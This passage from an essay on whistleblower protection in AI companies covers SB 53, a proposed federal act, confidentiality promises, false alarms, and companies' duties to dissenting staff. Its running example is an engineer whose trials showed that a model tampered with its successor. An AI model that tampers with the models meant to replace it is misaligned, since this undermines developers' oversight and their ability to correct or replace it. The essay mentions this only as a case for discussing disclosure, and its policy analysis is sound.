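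Sayidali and colleagues also object that SB 53 sets too high a threshold for catastrophic risk. For example, a risk that an employee expected to kill 20 people could fall below it.

They prefer the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025. It would protect AI employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. It would also stop companies from using contracts signed in advance to force disputes into private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, extended to contractors, as an amendment to the annual defense bill. When Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August, the proposal had not yet received a vote.

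The "substantial and specific" test may still be hard to meet for dangers from AI. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that experts disagree about the risks and can't easily say when they will arrive. It mentions a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. Sayidali and colleagues are less worried, because courts have not read the existing test to mean that a catastrophe must happen first. The engineer's six trials would probably be enough to meet the test, but Coxon's general warning probably would not.

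The looser test would work well for confidential reports to a regulator, who can check them and ignore the mistaken ones. It would be too loose for public disclosures, because it might protect someone who published a method for making a virus, sincerely believing this would shock the industry into stopping.

Even with a well-written law, it isn't always possible to tell why a company fired someone. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, a few weeks after she had opposed a launch and warned about child safety. OpenAI denied any connection and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 helps with such disputes because once an employee shows that her report contributed to the company's action against her, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that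 it would have taken the same action anyway.

Protection from retaliation removes only one of the reasons employees stay silent. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that the risk of retaliation had discouraged at least 13 of the 30 whistleblowers it examined, and that at least 12 had doubted anyone would act. All 30 spoke up anyway, and nobody knows how many others had the same doubts and kept quiet.

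### Promises, loyalty and false alarms

An employee who signs a confidentiality agreement has made a promise, and companies often have good reasons to ask for it. Novakovic argues that breaking such a promise can leave a "moral residue" even when it is justified, so the whistleblower may owe an apology or some other repair. But the people a catastrophe would kill never agreed to the promise, and two parties can't cancel what they owe a third by signing a contract. The promise is a better guide to how much the engineer should reveal than to whether she should speak. She can withhold the training method and still tell the public that the model tampered with its successor and that the staff disagree about the fix.

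Philosophers disagree about whether employees owe a company any loyalty. Some think they do, unless something more important outweighs it. Others see employment as a simple exchange of money for labor. Loyalty to colleagues is easier to defend, since innocent people could lose their jobs after a disclosure. But many people join AI companies because of a stated mission to develop the technology safely, and someone who objects to a dangerous project may be more loyal to that mission than the managers who approved the project.

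False alarms are a more serious concern. If the engineer is wrong, she may damage a company that had solved its problem and make legislators less willing to believe the next warning. She can reduce this risk by stating her estimate of 5%, reporting that two colleagues disagree, and separating what she found in the logs from what she fears. Her employer would then have little basis for calling the statement alarmist, although newspapers might still leave out the 5%.

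### What a company owes staff who disagree

A company that asks people to build something it considers extremely dangerous owes them candor as well as protection from being fired. It should tell them, before they join, how large its leaders think the risk is. It should also tell staff about serious safety failures in the models they work on, unless there is a specific reason to restrict the details. The engineer can't make an informed decision about staying if another team has found the same tampering in a second model and nobody has told her.

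Employees who object to a project also deserve an answer. The company could give them a written reply from someone who didn't approve the project, let them take the matter to an outside body, and include their disagreement in its risk report. It doesn't have to do what they want, because their colleagues may be right.

Written promises to protect employees who speak up are a start. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored Microsoft at 75% for its speak-up culture, quoting a framework that offers protection from retaliation and the option of anonymity. A better test would be how many people have used the reporting channel and what changed as a result. Employees' shares in the company are a harder problem. Even without a non-disparagement agreement, an employee with $2 million in company stock knows that a frightening disclosure could reduce its value. Companies could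 let staff sell some of their shares earlier, which would at least reduce how much money they could lose by speaking out.

Even if a company does all this, its employees' freedom to speak may not excuse it from publishing bad news itself, because they may all stay silent. If 20 people know about a failure and each has an independent 10% chance of speaking publicly, there is an 88% chance that at least one will. If only three people know, the chance falls to 27%. The real figures would probably be lower, because colleagues share the same lawyers, managers and fears. The most sensitive facts about internal models are also likely to be known by the fewest people.

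The argument also shifts the company's duty to the people least able to carry it out. An employee may know about one failed test without knowing whether another team has fixed the problem, and she may lose her career for reporting it. The company can assemble the full record and publish it with far less risk to any one person. If employees are free to speak, the public can find out when a company leaves something out, but the company still has to publish the record.
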